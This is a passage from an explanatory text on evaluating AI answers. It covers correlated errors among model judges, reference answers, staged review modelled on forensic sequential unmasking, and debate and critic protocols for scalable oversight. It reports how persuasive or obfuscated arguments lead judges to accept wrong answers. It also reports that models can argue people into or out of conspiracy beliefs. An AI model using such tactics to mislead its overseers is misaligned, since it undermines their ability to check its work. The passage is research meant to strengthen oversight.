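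A lookup is useful only if the source didn't get its information from the model or from the same mistaken page, and if someone reads it properly. Real links made people less likely to accept wrong answers in the trivia experiment, but a model that checks citations may miss claims that the cited passage doesn't support. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Qian and colleagues in which model judges accepted such claims.

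Running a program is only as reliable a check as the tests used. If the model that wrote the program also wrote the tests, one misreading of the task can produce a faulty program and tests that it passes. The evaluator should therefore write the tests from the original request, or ask someone who has not seen the program to do so.

Proof checkers, programs that verify every logical step, leave the least room for a persuasive mistake in the reasoning. But someone first has to translate the question into formal language. Suppose the question is whether every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes, and the translation leaves out the word "prime". The checker will accept a valid proof of the trivial claim that every such number is the sum of two odd numbers. A person who understands the question should compare it with the formal statement before reading the model's account of why they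 match.

### When different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind the trivia experiment, tested whether a second model from another company is as independent a witness as it looks. The study used two large collections of multiple-choice answers, one covering 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other covering 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

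When both models in a pair were wrong, those in the smaller group chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the larger group, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for those connections. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no published link between them.

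Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people might converge on them too. Mistakes in the answer key would also create false agreement, since two accurate models may both give the right answer and be marked wrong. This could explain part of the link with accuracy. But whatever leads two models to choose the same tempting wrong option, their agreement is weak evidence for an evaluator.

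Agreement between two models is evidence that an answer is right, but it is weaker evidence when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, the second model would agree with 70% of the first model's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Agreement would then raise the chance that the first model is right from 70% to 94%. Now suppose the second model also fails on 70% of the questions the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. It would then agree with 87% of the first model's right answers and 42% of its wrong ones, so agreement would raise the chance to only 83%.

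Kim, Garg and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked any mistake that matched its own as correct. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when judges read written answers. They first measured how alike two models were from their multiple-choice answers:

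similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Subtracting it matters because two accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Observed agreement uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so two models that favour wrong options count as alike only if they favour the same one.

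Nine judges, working without reference answers, then marked 39 models' written answers to the same questions. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and this link remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for the answering model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, however, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

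These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer judges also repeat one another's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one judge made when grading health conversations. Three language models from other developers repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. An evaluator who wants a second model as corroboration should therefore choose it by how rarely it repeats the first model's known mistakes, rather than by which company made it.

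### Judging against a reference answer

A judge with a reference answer can check another answer by comparing the two, without solving the problem. In one experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with neither a reference nor background information had a balanced accuracy of 64.5%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%.) Accuracy rose to 85.2% with background information and to 91.9% with a reference answer instead. With the reference, the judge rejected 4.4% of the correct answers, which implies that it accepted about 12% of the wrong ones. Part of the reference's advantage was easy to gain, because a correct answer simply repeated the reference.

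The benefit may be smaller on other tasks. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a multilingual study of how well model judges agreed with people. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best judge scored 0.69 to 0.75 with reference answers and 0.63 to 0.68 without them.

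A reference can also make a judge too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave a model judge official answers to legal questions and compared its verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with human ratings. The judge accepted only about 3% of the answers that humans rated wrong, but it rejected 15% of those they rated right. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the official ones. The human raters also used the official answers, so their agreement with the judge could not reveal mistakes in those answers.

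The problem is greater when many different answers would be acceptable. A good summary can include facts that another good summary leaves out, so a mismatch with the reference is weak evidence that a sentence is false. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also tested judges on 310 summaries and found signs that a reference summary led them to mark more correct sentences as wrong, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two ways of scoring the verdicts.

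A judge may also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones. For example, the reference answer to a question about a top goalkeeper might name someone who had never played football. Thirteen models had to mark an answer as correct if it matched the reference, regardless of their own knowledge. Each model was given one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement.

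When judging answers to a set of science questions, GPT-4o was 98.5% accurate with the original reference answers and 49.8% accurate with random replacements. A judge that followed only its own knowledge would have scored close to zero with the replacements, because it would have accepted the answer it should reject and rejected the one it should accept. A score near 50% is consistent with rejecting both, and the researchers found that judges often rejected answers that matched the replacement. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with what the judge already believed.

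A judge that resists a false reference could help an evaluator find mistakes in an answer key. But evaluators need references most where the judge's own knowledge is wrong or out of date. If the judge overrides the reference in those cases, the verdict depends on the same knowledge that the reference was meant to check. Asking judges to reason step by step, showing them examples and giving them more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. However, a version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason scored 85.2% on the replaced science references, compared with 49.3% for the standard version.

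When a question has one short answer, an ordinary program can make the comparison and avoid the problem. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found this the most precise of the checks it measured. For longer answers, the evaluator can test whether the judge uses the reference. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, had its judges mark three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to another case, and a text that only repeated the facts. The solution to another case is especially useful because it is expert legal writing that answers the wrong question, so a judge that gives it a high mark is rewarding how the text reads.

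### When no independent evidence exists

Even when there is no source to consult, code to run or reference answer to compare against, it is often possible to check something the answer implies. If a model attributes a machine's failure to an overheated part, an engineer can look for heat damage, even though the explanation never mentioned any. This check is useful only if heat damage would be unlikely under the rival explanations.

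If nothing of this kind is available, the judge should leave the answer marked as unverified and keep the estimate it had before reading the explanation, unless the explanation contains steps that the judge can check. If 70% of earlier answers to similar questions were correct, that supports a 70% estimate, however good the explanation is. Whether 70% is high enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so it may be enough for choosing a film but not a drug.

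An evaluator who needs only a model's overall accuracy can still correct the judge's scores with a calibration set, if experts can label a random sample of the answers. Each model needs its own set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a mathematics test in which Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 had almost identical true accuracies, 73.8% and 73.5%. A model judge gave them raw scores of 77.6% and 82.2%, so Qwen looked clearly better. Correcting both scores with the same estimates of *R* and *W* widened the false gap from about 5 points to 9, because the judge made different mistakes on the two models' answers. Correcting each score with a separate checked sample for that model gave 74.2% and 75.2%, which did not differ significantly.

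The corrected figure applies to the whole set of answers and does not show which unchecked ones are wrong. If experts cannot check even a sample, as with forecasts about the distant future, the evaluator should report the result as the judge's approval rate, not the model's accuracy.

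## Deciding what the judge sees and when

A judge's own opinion can count as independent evidence about an AI's answer only if the judge forms it before reading the AI's explanation. If the explanation shaped the opinion, agreement between the judge and the AI proves little. Forensic science has the same problem when an examiner who should be checking the police theory already knows it. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes how courts then count the same evidence twice. Suppose a DNA examiner learns that an eyewitness has identified the suspect, and this sways the examiner's reading of an ambiguous sample. The identification then reaches the court both as testimony and through the DNA result.

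### How forensic examiners control the order of evidence

An examiner who compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's clean print may notice a ridge ending in the clean print and then "find" it in the smudge. Linear sequential unmasking, which forensic scientists proposed in 2015, guards against this by controlling the order in which the examiner sees the prints. The examiner first studies the crime-scene print alone and records its distinctive features and a level of confidence, and only then sees the suspect's print. The examiner can still revise the first analysis, but *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the method limits such changes and requires a record of them.

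An expanded version for experts of all kinds followed in 2021. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist, for example, should examine the body before hearing other information about the case. These criteria can conflict, since a witness statement may be both highly relevant and highly biasing. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for applying the method to real cases.

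There is good evidence that context can change experts' conclusions. Dror cites tests in which fingerprint experts reached conflicting conclusions about the same prints when the background information changed. Examiners learn about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time, although it has no bearing on whether two prints match. Dror also argues that neither experience nor a determination to be fair protects people from this bias.

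Information from a machine can have a similar effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared a culprit's face with three possible matches. They thought a candidate looked more like the culprit when a score supposedly from the technology showed a closer match, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. Randomly assigned information about past crimes also made a candidate look more similar, and people more often misidentified that candidate as the culprit. All the candidates were innocent, but 74% of people in the test with scores and 57% in the test with past crimes picked one. Some would have done so without any cue, so the evidence of bias is the shift towards the candidates that the random information favoured.

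The method also has practical drawbacks. Someone has to know the case well enough to choose the tests, and that person can't also be the shielded examiner. *Sequential Unmasking*, a proposal for DNA laboratories, gives this job to a case manager, which may be hard to arrange in a small laboratory. Sometimes the biasing information is also part of the evidence. A pathologist cannot perform an autopsy without seeing the dead person's race, although Dror points out that they could assess the X-rays without knowing it.

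Context sways experts, but this does not show that controlling the order in which they see it makes them more accurate. That is hard to test in real criminal cases because nobody knows for certain which conclusions are right. Evaluators of AI answers can test it whenever they have reference answers.

### Four things an evaluator can hide

In an AI evaluation, the question and any source material correspond to the crime-scene print, the AI's answer to the suspect's print, and its explanation to the story of the case. An evaluator can hide the answer, the explanation, the model's identity or other judges' verdicts, each for a different reason.

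| Hidden from the judge | What this prevents | What the judge loses |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | Accepting an answer because the reasons sound good | Proofs and errors that appear only in the reasoning |
| The answer | Approaching the question with the AI's answer in mind | Time, because the judge has to attempt the question |
| The model's identity | Trust or distrust based on reputation | A rough guide to how often the model is right |
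| Other judges' verdicts | Copying, which makes one opinion look like several | A warning that someone else has found an error |

In the mole and headline studies, the AI's answer alone accounted for most of the effect on people's judgements, so a judge who is to form an independent view should start without the answer as well as the explanation. But the evaluator shouldn't hide the explanation permanently. Unlike a suspect's criminal record, which contains no information about the ridges in a fingerprint, an explanation may contain relevant evidence, such as a valid proof or an obvious mistake.

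Knowing which model wrote an answer helps someone decide whether to act on it, because a model with a good record is more likely to be right. When the purpose is to measure the model, its identity should stay hidden, because otherwise a well-regarded model will get credit for its reputation as well as its answers. Deleting the name may not be enough, because a judge who is familiar with the model's writing style can still recognize it.

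Judges should not see other judges' verdicts at least until they have recorded their own. In a 2024 case that Dror describes, an Oregon court barred testimony that a second firearms examiner had verified the first examiner's conclusions, because the second examiner knew those conclusions before starting. Telling a model judge in its instructions that an answer has "passed review" would create the same problem.

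### Deciding before or after seeing the AI

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which predates today's language models, compared several ways to make people think before following an AI's suggestion. Some of the 199 participants had to make a decision before seeing the suggestion, while others had to request it or wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

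Xu and colleagues tested the order of diagnosis and advice using language-model explanations. They randomly assigned the people in their skin study to one of two procedures. In the human-first procedure, people made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. In the AI-first procedure, they saw the advice with the photograph, made a diagnosis and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden.

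The table gives the AI-first result minus the human-first result, in percentage points with 95% intervals. As before, a "deferential" person is one who got every case wrong that the AI got wrong.

| | Lay people | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.7) | +2.0 (−5.0 to 9.1) |
| Share of deferential people, with written explanations | +7.4 (−3.2 to 17.9) | +12.1 (−4.4 to 28.6) |

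These figures adjust for age, experience and other differences. Before adjustment, seeing the AI first raised the deferential share by 8.4 points among lay people, averaged across all types of explanation, and by 19 points among physicians with written explanations. None of these increases was statistically significant after adjustment. According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. These results don't support so strong a conclusion.

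Order could still matter despite the similar final accuracy, because the AI was wrong on only two of each lay person's 12 photographs. Suppose that the extra 8.4% of people who deferred would each have caught one of the two errors if they had decided first. Seeing the AI first would then lower accuracy by 4.2 points on the photographs with wrong advice, but by only 0.7 points overall, a drop the study could easily miss. Given the observed overall difference of half a point, accuracy on photographs with right advice would then have been almost identical in the two procedures. A test of whether order affects how often people accept wrong answers needs many more wrong answers.

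Hiding advice after people have seen it seems to do little. When lay people in the AI-first procedure reconsidered without the advice, their accuracy changed by 0.2 points. They may have remembered the advice, or they may have had no new reason to change their minds. The two procedures are also harder to compare because one group made its final decisions with the advice on screen and the other did not.

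Written explanations may be especially risky when physicians see them first. In an interview with Columbia DBMI, Xu described "particularly strong deference" in that case. Showing the written explanation first raised the share of deferential physicians by 12 points, while showing the bare prediction first barely changed it. But the difference between these two effects could be due to chance. Zewe reports that the researchers suggest having users give a diagnosis first and then having the AI point out other conditions to consider.

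### Recording evidence before giving a verdict

It is easier to hide information from a language model than from a person, because the evaluator can start a new session for each verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tested how judges react to irrelevant labels, and whether making them record evidence first protects them. In most of its experiments, a language model wrote two paraphrases with the same meaning, and a judge decided which was the better summary of a document or declared a tie. Labels attributed one paraphrase to a language model and the other to an older program that extracts sentences. The test had five conditions:

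| Condition | What the judge saw |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| True | The "correct" labels |
| Flipped | The labels swapped |
| Placebo | A credible-looking badge with no information about quality |
| Delayed | Swapped labels, then the "correct" ones after a first verdict |

(A language model wrote both paraphrases, so even the "correct" labels were partly fictional here.)

The researchers compared three ways of judging. In the plain method, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the criteria method, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the locked-notes method, it wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations. It could not edit the notes afterwards and had to base its scores, and then its verdict, only on those notes.

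The table shows the range across five small judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The last two rows show how far verdicts moved towards a summary that the researchers had padded with repetition or reworded to sound more confident.

| | Plain | Criteria | Locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties in the blind condition | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts changed after delayed labels | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
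| Shift towards padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift towards confident summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |

The locked notes made verdicts much steadier. This may be partly because judges using them usually declared a tie, which was reasonable for two equivalent texts and left no preference to reverse. But ties cannot fully explain the result, because judges using the criteria method also declared many ties in the blind condition and still changed most of their verdicts after seeing the delayed labels. Judges using the criteria method were also the most swayed by padding and confident wording, perhaps because a checklist gives them more places to reward such features, for instance by treating length as completeness.

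It is less clear that the labels themselves caused the changes in the delayed condition, because no condition asked judges to reconsider without new labels. Some judges may have changed their verdicts simply because they had to answer again. The results for flipped labels add to this doubt, because these labels hardly drew judges using the plain method towards the summary the labels favoured, yet the same judges changed about 80% of their verdicts when the labels switched back. With true labels, all of these judges' movement was towards the favoured summary, but this score measures only the direction of movement, not its size.

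The locked-notes method also differs from sequential unmasking. In the published prompt, the judge sees the labels next to the summaries while writing its notes, so the labels could influence which passages it quotes. An evaluator can combine the two safeguards by hiding the labels until the notes are complete.

More importantly, this study tested preferences between summaries, so it had no factual answers to mark right or wrong. It offers evidence that locked notes make verdicts more stable, but doesn't show that verdicts become more accurate. A judge that writes down a false claim and then sticks to its notes will be consistently wrong. The study also reported no confidence intervals. Anyone using locked notes on factual answers should therefore first measure how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, both with and without the notes.

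### A staged procedure

These findings suggest a procedure in which the judge forms a first opinion before seeing the AI's case but can still learn from that case afterward. No study described here has tested the whole procedure. A program or a second person, acting like a forensic case manager, keeps the hidden material from the judge and removes the model's name and any earlier verdicts.

1. The judge sees the question and any source material, and tries to answer it. A judge who cannot do so writes down a best guess or what a right answer would have to satisfy.
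2. The judge sees the AI's answer, marks it correct or incorrect, and records a level of confidence. This verdict is locked.
3. The judge reads the explanation.
4. The judge gives a second verdict and level of confidence.
5. If the verdict has changed, the judge gives a reason that someone else can check. Otherwise, the first verdict stands.

To give a checkable reason, a judge must identify a particular claim, say how they tested it and show why it matters to the answer. "I looked up both populations, and Brazil has about half of South America's people" is a checkable reason, but "The explanation is thorough" is not. The judge must show why the claim matters because an explanation can contain many true statements that don't support its conclusion. The ARC judges described earlier checked an explanation's own examples carefully and still accepted the wrong answer. Someone who has not read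 the explanation should repeat the judge's check for a sample of the changes.

In an invented example, a judge reviews 100 answers, half of them wrong. The judge accepts 35 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones before reading the explanations, and changes some of the verdicts afterward.

| | 50 right answers | 50 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted before the explanation | 35 | 20 |
| Changed to "correct", with a checkable reason | +6 | +2 |
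| Changed to "correct", without one | +3 | +8 |
| Changed to "incorrect", with a checkable reason | −1 | −5 |
| Changed to "incorrect", without one | −1 | −1 |
| Accepted if every change counts | 42 | 24 |
| Accepted if only changes with checkable reasons count | 40 | 17 |

If every change counts, the explanations raise accuracy from 65% to 68% but also raise acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 48%. If only changes with checkable reasons count, accuracy rises to 73% and acceptance of wrong answers falls to 34%. Discrimination (*d′*) is about 0.8 before the explanations, 1.0 if every change counts and 1.3 under the stricter rule.

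The rule helps here because most of the changes it blocks are mistakes. The judge moved to "correct" without a checkable reason 11 times, and eight of those answers were wrong. If eight had been right and three wrong instead, the rule would have lowered accuracy by 5 points. People sometimes recognise a good argument without being able to say exactly why, and the rule discards that knowledge.

The rule's effect on accuracy also depends on the share of answers that are right. If 90 of the 100 answers were right and the judge's rates on right and wrong answers stayed the same, the rule would lower accuracy from about 81% to 79%, although it would still cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 48% to 34%. An evaluator should therefore keep both verdicts and all the reasons, and use a calibration set to decide which changes to count.

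A model judge can follow the same steps, but it should judge the answer alone in one session and the answer with its explanation in another, so that it cannot simply repeat or defend its first verdict. If the verdicts differ, the judge can be asked in a third session for a checkable reason to prefer one over the other, without being told which came first.

Keeping both verdicts also helps to separate the answer's influence from the explanation's, as the staged experiment on visual puzzles did. But a randomly assigned group that sees only the answer is still needed, because people who judge twice may change their verdict just by thinking for longer. To measure the explanation's effect, an evaluator could give some judges a second look without the explanation.

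### What the stages cost

The most obvious drawback is the extra time. Suppose a person takes three minutes to judge an answer with its explanation, and seven minutes to attempt the question, judge the answer alone and judge it again with the explanation. For 100 answers, the total rises from 5 hours to almost 12. An evaluator who can't use the full procedure on every answer could use it on a random sample and on answers where a mistake would do serious harm. There is little reason to use it where a program can compare the answer with a trusted reference. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues also suggests that people may dislike having to think first, and tired or annoyed judges may rush the early stages.

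Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people who had already made a judgement usually kept it even when an AI correctly contradicted them. First guesses are especially likely to be wrong on questions like those in the trivia experiment, which most people got wrong on their own. A judge who writes down the same wrong answer as the AI may treat the match as confirmation.

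In the skin study, typing a diagnosis before seeing the AI's did not stop many physicians from taking better advice. Almost all of those who decided first began with a wrong answer, yet their final accuracy was only 2 points below that of physicians who saw the AI first. The interval allows for a loss of up to 9 points. An evaluator can further reduce the risk that judges defend their first guess by letting them record "I don't know" alongside it.

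The third drawback is that judges can miss errors visible only in the reasoning, as in the Toyota example, if the evaluator never shows the explanation or if they stop reading once they have made up their minds. Strong model judges accepted fewer of a weaker model's wrong answers when they could read its trace. Judges should therefore read the explanation even when their own answer matches the AI's, and look as carefully for a reason to reject the answer as for a reason to accept it.

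## Presenting the case against the answer

A judge who follows the staged procedure forms a view before reading the AI's explanation, but still reads only one argument. In common-law courts, the defence can answer the prosecution's account with its own. This adversarial principle implies that a judge who reads a coherent case for an AI's answer should also read the best case against it.

In Pennington and Hastie's mock trial, presenting the defence evidence in story order lowered convictions but did not necessarily make verdicts more accurate. A good lawyer can defend a guilty client, and in a study by Palta and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote arguments against both right and wrong options. Presenting the case against an answer therefore helps only if the objections reduce belief in wrong answers more than in right ones.

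### Who argues and for what

Researchers have tried several ways of presenting opposing arguments to a judge. They usually compare these methods with a setup in which a single adviser defends one assigned answer.

| Arrangement | Who argues | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided explanation | One model argues for and against the same answer | Both arguments |
| Separate critic | One model answers and another looks for faults | The answer, its explanation and the critique |
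| Debate | Two models defend different answers | Their exchange, often over several rounds |
| Single adviser | One model defends an assigned answer | That model's case, sometimes with replies to the judge's questions |

Researchers call the single-adviser arrangement "consultancy" and usually assign the adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the adviser would then score 50%, so debate can beat consultancy without being very useful. A harder test is whether judges do better with debate than with no help.

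*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces consultancy to a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, in which many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing for the truth gave them no consistent advantage. Later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments, although a correction may carry more authority than an opponent's objection.

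### Both sides from one model

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of two-sided explanations in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. GPT-3.5 read ten Wikipedia paragraphs about each claim, then gave a verdict and an explanation. Its verdict was right 78% of the time.

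The table shows people's accuracy when the model's verdict was right and when it was wrong. For *d′* and *c*, agreement with the model again counts as acceptance, even in groups that did not see its verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy, model right | Accuracy, model wrong | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Search results | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
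| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Search results and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

When the model was wrong, people agreed with it 65% of the time after reading a one-sided explanation, but only 44% of the time after reading both sides. However, people who read both sides also agreed with fewer of the model's right verdicts. The second argument seems to have made people less willing to agree with the model without making them better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones, since *d′*, which measures that ability, was almost the same in both groups. Each group judged only about 70 wrong verdicts, so the true difference in *d′* could be about half a point in either direction.

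Compared with one-sided text, two-sided text raised accuracy by 21 points when the model was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the model was right. It would therefore give higher accuracy overall only if the model were right less than 60% of the time (21/(21 + 14)).

Showing both sides did not significantly beat search either. When the model was wrong, accuracy was 56% with both sides and 54% with search results, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be almost 20 points in either direction. Search took about 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1 minute for a one-sided explanation.

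The two-sided group also never saw the model's verdict, which may explain some of its advantage over the one-sided group. People who saw only the claim also did better than the one-sided group when the model was wrong, even though they had no opposing argument. To isolate the effect of the second argument, an evaluator should show both groups the verdict.

Si and colleagues also asked people how they had decided. In about 42% of their reasons, people in the two-sided group compared the strength of the two arguments. In another 27%, both explanations supported the same answer because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the other one. A model that argued better for false claims would remove this clue. Palod and colleagues got their more encouraging result for two-sided explanations on exam problems, where readers could check some of the reasoning.

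### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judges read three rounds of argument but not the story. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story.

| Help given to the judge | People | Model judges |
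|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate beat both comparisons by a wide margin, although a model judge that could read the story was more accurate still, at about 92%. Khan and colleagues then made the arguments more persuasive, for example by generating up to 32 versions and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Model judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as advisers did. Pressure to persuade can apparently favour the truth when two sides compete, whereas one-sided pressure made wrong answers more convincing in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

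This result depended on the verified quotations. Model judges did best when debaters could show only quotations, worse when they could add arguments, and worst with arguments alone. Debate therefore helped largely by giving the judge independent evidence, while the arguments around that evidence gave the wrong side a chance to mislead. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct.

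### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. They used nine tasks and four model judges, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters.

On the three tasks where only the debaters could read an article, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than without help. On the other tasks, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Across the text tasks in this second group, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than without help, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The weakest judge did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. On the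 image questions, debate gave no significant gain.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with the single adviser, but this result depends partly on how often the adviser had to defend a wrong answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the adviser, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. When an opponent challenged the model's choice, judges accepted far fewer wrong answers but also somewhat fewer right ones. The base-rate trap recurred on the tasks with a hidden article, where the model chose correctly 88% of the time and judges were therefore more accurate overall without the opponent.

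### Debates with people and newer models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, using Claude Opus 4.5 to argue. One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed is likely to choose the second option, which is wrong.

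In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started below 50%, so guessing on the second answer would have raised its score. There was also no control group that answered twice without reading anything.

Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before a discussion. Judging by the published percentages, the three groups together had 324 people, and their accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. That ten-point rise is a better estimate of the benefit than the 16 points in the main group. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) similarly tested people on COVID-19 claims, but didn't let them see the sources. According to Carro and colleagues, accuracy in that study started higher and rose less.

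Model judges had mixed results with the same debates.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these judges probably knew the relevant facts already, so debate could add little information and had more correct answers to overturn. Carro and colleagues think this explains why their model judges gained less than the judges in Khan and colleagues' study, who could not have known what happened in the story.

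### Finding, showing and recognising a fault

The argument for hearing the other side assumes that, when an answer is wrong, the opposing side can find the fault, present it in a form the judge can check, and get the judge to recognise it. If each step succeeds 80% of the time once the previous one has succeeded, all three succeed about 51% of the time (0.8³). A judge who would otherwise accept 60% of wrong answers would still accept about 29%.

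*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested critics that could agree or disagree with an answer to a programming problem or an ARC puzzle. In three of five pairings of critic and judge, adding the critic reduced how often the judge accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 points and barely changed how often it rejected right ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did not improve. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second adviser did not produce the same gain, so the benefit did not come simply from more text.

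A debater can spread a false argument over so many steps that even a strong opponent knows something is wrong but cannot find the bad step. Theorists call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate designed to avoid it.

Si and colleagues give the example of a false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The argument against the claim correctly said that he ranks fifth, but the supporting argument repeated that he ranks third and cited Wikipedia. A reader who saw only these two arguments could not tell which was right. In the story debates, debaters could quote the story, but Khan and colleagues found that the most common cause of human judges' mistakes was a weak case from the correct side, usually because it had picked poor quotations.

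A judge can fail to recognise a flaw even when a debater points it out. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly, and traced 11 of the mistakes to the judge's own logic. The losing debater had often identified the real flaw. Judges may also check less when they have a critic. In one of the pairings that did not improve in *Debate Helps Weak Judges*, reviewers found that the judge had checked the answer for itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judge was summarising the critic's claims when it should have tested them.

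An evaluator can test the premises separately on wrong answers with known faults, first counting how often the critic names the real fault. If the critic usually does but the judge's verdict does not change, a person can read the critiques to see whether they lacked evidence or the judge overlooked it, because a better critic will not help a judge who ignores sound objections.

### Objections to right answers

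Success on those premises does not show what happens when the answer is right. Any claim that a right answer has a serious fault is false, but a fluent objection can still persuade a judge to reject the answer, just as a fluent explanation can persuade a judge to accept a wrong one.

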